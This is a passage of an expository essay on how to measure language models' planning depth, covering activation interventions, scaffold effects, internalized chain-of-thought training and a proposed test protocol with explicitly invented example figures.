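Changing the plan was much harder than reading it. Arghal and colleagues replaced the states in a single layer at the end of the prompt, where the plan had been decoded, but the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the states in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing the states in every layer at the grid tokens is much like giving the model a different grid.

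This objection is serious, but it does not refute the third premise, because a plan may be spread over many layers and tokens, and because interventions have worked in chess and Sokoban networks. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes existing probes as coarse and indirect and recommends more causal tests. For large language models, most evidence about depth will have to come from behavior with written reasoning switched off, with internal tests as a check where they work.

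### Predicting behavior elsewhere

The fourth premise is the weakest. Li and colleagues ran the same 63 command-line tasks with several scaffolds. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 31. In PI, a leaner scaffold, Claude completed 19 and Astra completed 38. Because the models' ranking reversed, no single score for each model could predict both results.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, calculate how far each pairing of model and scaffold departs from a simple sum of the two effects:

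residual = pair's score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

If the effects added up, every residual would be zero. In the invented two-by-two example, each residual is either +4.5 or −4.5 points. Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to the percentage of runs that ended normally with a result the benchmark could score. For Kimi K2.7 in OpenAI's Codex, the residual was −17.6 points on a set of software bugs and +14.4 on a test of planning over long contexts. So a model and scaffold that work well together on one task may work badly together on another.

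However, many of these differences have nothing to do with planning. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never finished. Astra mostly avoids this by setting its own limits. OpenHands ends a run when an agent keeps repeating the same failed action, and it ended 48 Kimi K3 runs because the model kept resending an incomplete edit command. A measure of planning depth should predict success on other tasks that require the same depth, under the same rules about written reasoning, but we shouldn't expect it to predict failures like these.

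There is a precedent for separating a general tendency from performance. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. Everitt and colleagues tested each ability the task required separately, then simulated the combined task to estimate how tall the model's tower would be if it used those abilities fully. Suppose that estimate is 17 cm, random choices give an average of 15 cm, and the model actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/2, or 0.75.

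The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and a measure of depth would need similar consistency. Every model also took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first part of a larger job. By analogy, a model that can look six steps ahead when a puzzle requires it may not do so in ordinary work.

Planning ability can also distort this measure. If a model can do each part of a task but can't see how the parts fit together, its failure to plan will look like a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although they needed a hint on some tasks. A test of depth has the opposite problem, since a model that doesn't try hard will seem to plan less deeply than it can.

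### Where the model ends

All four premises depend on researchers knowing which computation belongs to the model, which isn't obvious with a chain of thought. The model produces the text, but software feeds it back in, and anyone with access can edit it before that happens.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. Before each reset, the person can read the board and add one word. Someone who puts away a notepad still remembers things, but a model carries only the tokens from one forward pass to the next. Systems store some of the model's internal results to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text. On this view, removing the chain of thought is more like removing someone's working memory than taking away a tool.

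The opposite view is that a chain of thought is a scaffold that the model writes for itself. It serves the same purpose as a plan that a programmer supplies, and a model may be able to follow a plan without being able to work one out internally.

A model's serial depth depends greatly on whether the text it writes counts as part of its computation. The 60-layer transformer has an opaque serial depth of 5,160 when the text is excluded, but if it writes 1,000 tokens and they are included, the longest chain could exceed five million operations. On path-finding puzzles, Qwen3-32B reached eight steps without written reasoning, but at least 20 after training to write the path backward.

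Counting written steps is not enough to separate a model's own depth from its scaffold. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes every number reaches 42 in six written steps. Another program could calculate two numbers at a time and write only the second, giving 1, 5, 42. It takes three written steps but still has to calculate the numbers it doesn't write.

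Redwood Research defines an AI system more broadly. Its definition includes an agent's text memories, the agent's summaries of its own context, and even a group of agents that communicate with one another, but excludes people and computers that the model reaches through tools. Text passed between the parts of the system doesn't add to opaque serial depth. If the agents exchanged hidden states instead, the longest chain through those states would count toward it.

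That approach is useful because it distinguishes what belongs to the system from what the system computes out of sight. A report on planning depth therefore needs at least one number for what the model can accomplish, counting its chain of thought as its own work, and another that excludes the chain of thought to measure what the model could plan without leaving a record.

### Training a model to absorb its written steps

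Training can move steps from the text into the model. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to multiply by writing out intermediate results. For 12 × 34, these are 48 and 360, which add up to 408. They then gradually deleted these results from the training examples, starting from the beginning, until the models wrote only the answer.

After this training, GPT-2 Small, a model with only 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without the written steps, which had originally taken up 246 tokens. The same model got 0% when trained from the start to give only the answer. The gains were smaller on grade-school word problems, where Mistral 7B scored 38% when trained to give only the answer, 51% after this training and 68% when it wrote out the steps.

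A researcher who tested GPT-2 Small without written reasoning would therefore get very different results depending on how it was trained. The architecture is the same in both cases, so Redwood Research treats opaque serial depth as unchanged when a model absorbs reasoning steps. A measurement of a model's own depth applies to one version of its weights, and further training may make it out of date.

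The model may perform some of the absorbed steps in parallel. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analyzed a model trained this way and found that it uses attention to store products of pairs of digits and retrieve them later. It can calculate many of these products at once, and it gets another forward pass for each digit of the answer. So 246 absorbed tokens don't amount to 246 dependent steps in a single pass.

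Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for parity (whether the number of ones is odd) in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. With their training schedule, a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the parity of k digits in log₂ k stages. Eight digits take three stages, the same number of rounds as adding eight numbers in pairs. In their experiments, the written steps also moved into deeper layers as training went on.

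Later methods have come closer to the accuracy of written reasoning. In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) trained models to imitate the overall pattern of another model's hidden states as it reasons, and came close to that accuracy on mathematics problems. However, *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that absorbed reasoning steps generalize poorly to arithmetic that differs from the training examples.

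Someone also has to know the steps before a model can absorb them. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis used the same method to take a small transformer from three-step puzzles to six-step ones. They argue that such results don't show whether models would find these strategies through ordinary training.

### Training a model inside a scaffold

Training can also make a model depend on its scaffold for planning. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in only one scaffold may come to rely on that scaffold's cues for when to reflect and when to stop, and then fail to plan for itself in a scaffold without them. KAT-Coder-V2.5, a coding model, was therefore trained in many scaffolds, from a bare ReAct loop to ones with explicit planning stages.

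*CoTrace* (2026) tries to credit the scaffold and the model separately for an agent's gains. Its system alternates between improving the scaffold and training the model, and tests each change with the other part held fixed. It generally keeps a change only if the agent solves more new tasks than it stops solving. With Qwen3.5-9B, the number of tasks solved rose from 78 to 88 out of 102. Changes to the scaffold accounted for four of the ten additional tasks and training for six, though repeated runs could differ by about two tasks.

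Those six tasks can't be credited to the model alone. The trained model improved in the scaffold that had produced its training data but got worse in others. Li and colleagues cite a larger difference from an experiment called Polar, in which reinforcement learning raised one model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the scaffold made by the model's own developer.

It is hard to isolate a model's own planning depth by testing it with and without its scaffold. If the model does badly without the scaffold, it may lack the ability to plan, or it may never have learned to start planning without a cue. Testing it in an unfamiliar scaffold that gives similar cues could help distinguish these two explanations, but outsiders rarely know which scaffolds a company used in training.

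### A measurement protocol

No single test avoids all these problems, but a combination could give a useful measurement.

Researchers generate new puzzles with a known minimum depth and check that simple shortcuts do no better than chance. They vary the number of branches separately from the depth. They use at least two unrelated kinds of puzzle, such as path-finding and an invented board game with forced sequences of moves.

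Each model attempts the same puzzles under three conditions. In the first, it outputs only the answer, and the researchers confirm that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. In the second, it can reason in writing up to a fixed limit but has no tools. In the third, it works in a full scaffold with a planner, a memory and a checker. *HarnessCompass* (2026) is a partial precedent. It switched off extended reasoning and started from a scaffold whose only tool was a command line, in order to isolate the effect of changes to the scaffold.

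*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) suggests comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of reasoning text: its own, a correct version supplied by researchers, a version with a small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text tests whether extra tokens help by themselves, and the error tests whether the model relies on what the text says.

Where a model's weights are available, researchers replace the internal state that represents an intermediate step with one from a different puzzle and see whether the model's first move changes. As a control, they make random changes of the same size.

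Researchers report chance-corrected skill at each depth instead of one average. They also report the prompt, the model version and anything they know about the model's training.

### The protocol with two invented models

The numbers in this example are invented. Models C and D attempt path-finding puzzles with four branches, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table shows their skill.

| Model and condition | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps | 12 steps | Average |
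|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, answer only | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| D, answer only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| C, written reasoning | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| D, written reasoning | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| C, full scaffold | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| D, full scaffold | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

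Models C and D look identical in the full scaffold, so a leaderboard of agents would not distinguish them. With written reasoning, D is slightly better. But when they can give only the answer, C's skill falls to one half at about 7.1 steps and D's at about 4.6, estimated by linear interpolation between the measured depths.

C's halfway point of 7.1 steps could be off by about 0.4 steps, because its skill at seven steps is uncertain. C answered 64% of the 400 puzzles at that depth correctly, which gives a skill of 0.52 with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way.

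The researchers then test what the answers depend on, using only puzzles that the model had answered correctly.

| Change | C's answer changes | D's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| One false link in the written reasoning, 5 steps | 30% | 75% |
| One false link in the written reasoning, 12 steps | 82% | 88% |
| Different internal state for an intermediate node, answer only, 7 steps | 46% | 7% |
| Random change to the internal state, answer only, 7 steps | 5% | 4% |

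C often ignores the false link in five-step puzzles, which it can usually solve without writing anything, but it usually follows the false link in twelve-step puzzles. This suggests that C works out the shorter paths internally and needs the text for the longer ones. If C were instead noticing the error by checking the link against the prompt, it should often notice it in the twelve-step puzzles too, because checking one link should be nearly as easy there.

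The internal changes support that interpretation for C at seven steps. D's result adds little evidence because its skill at that depth is only 0.08, which means most of its correct answers were guesses.

This doesn't show that C plans further ahead in general. The researchers still have to repeat the answer-only condition with the board game. The figures may describe something broader than path-finding if C's skill falls to one half at around seven moves there and D's at around five, but not if C's falls to one half at four. Even if the two models came out in the same order, the evidence would be weak, because that would happen half the time by chance. The researchers would need to test many more models and kinds of task. For goal-directedness, Everitt and colleagues suggest hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains.
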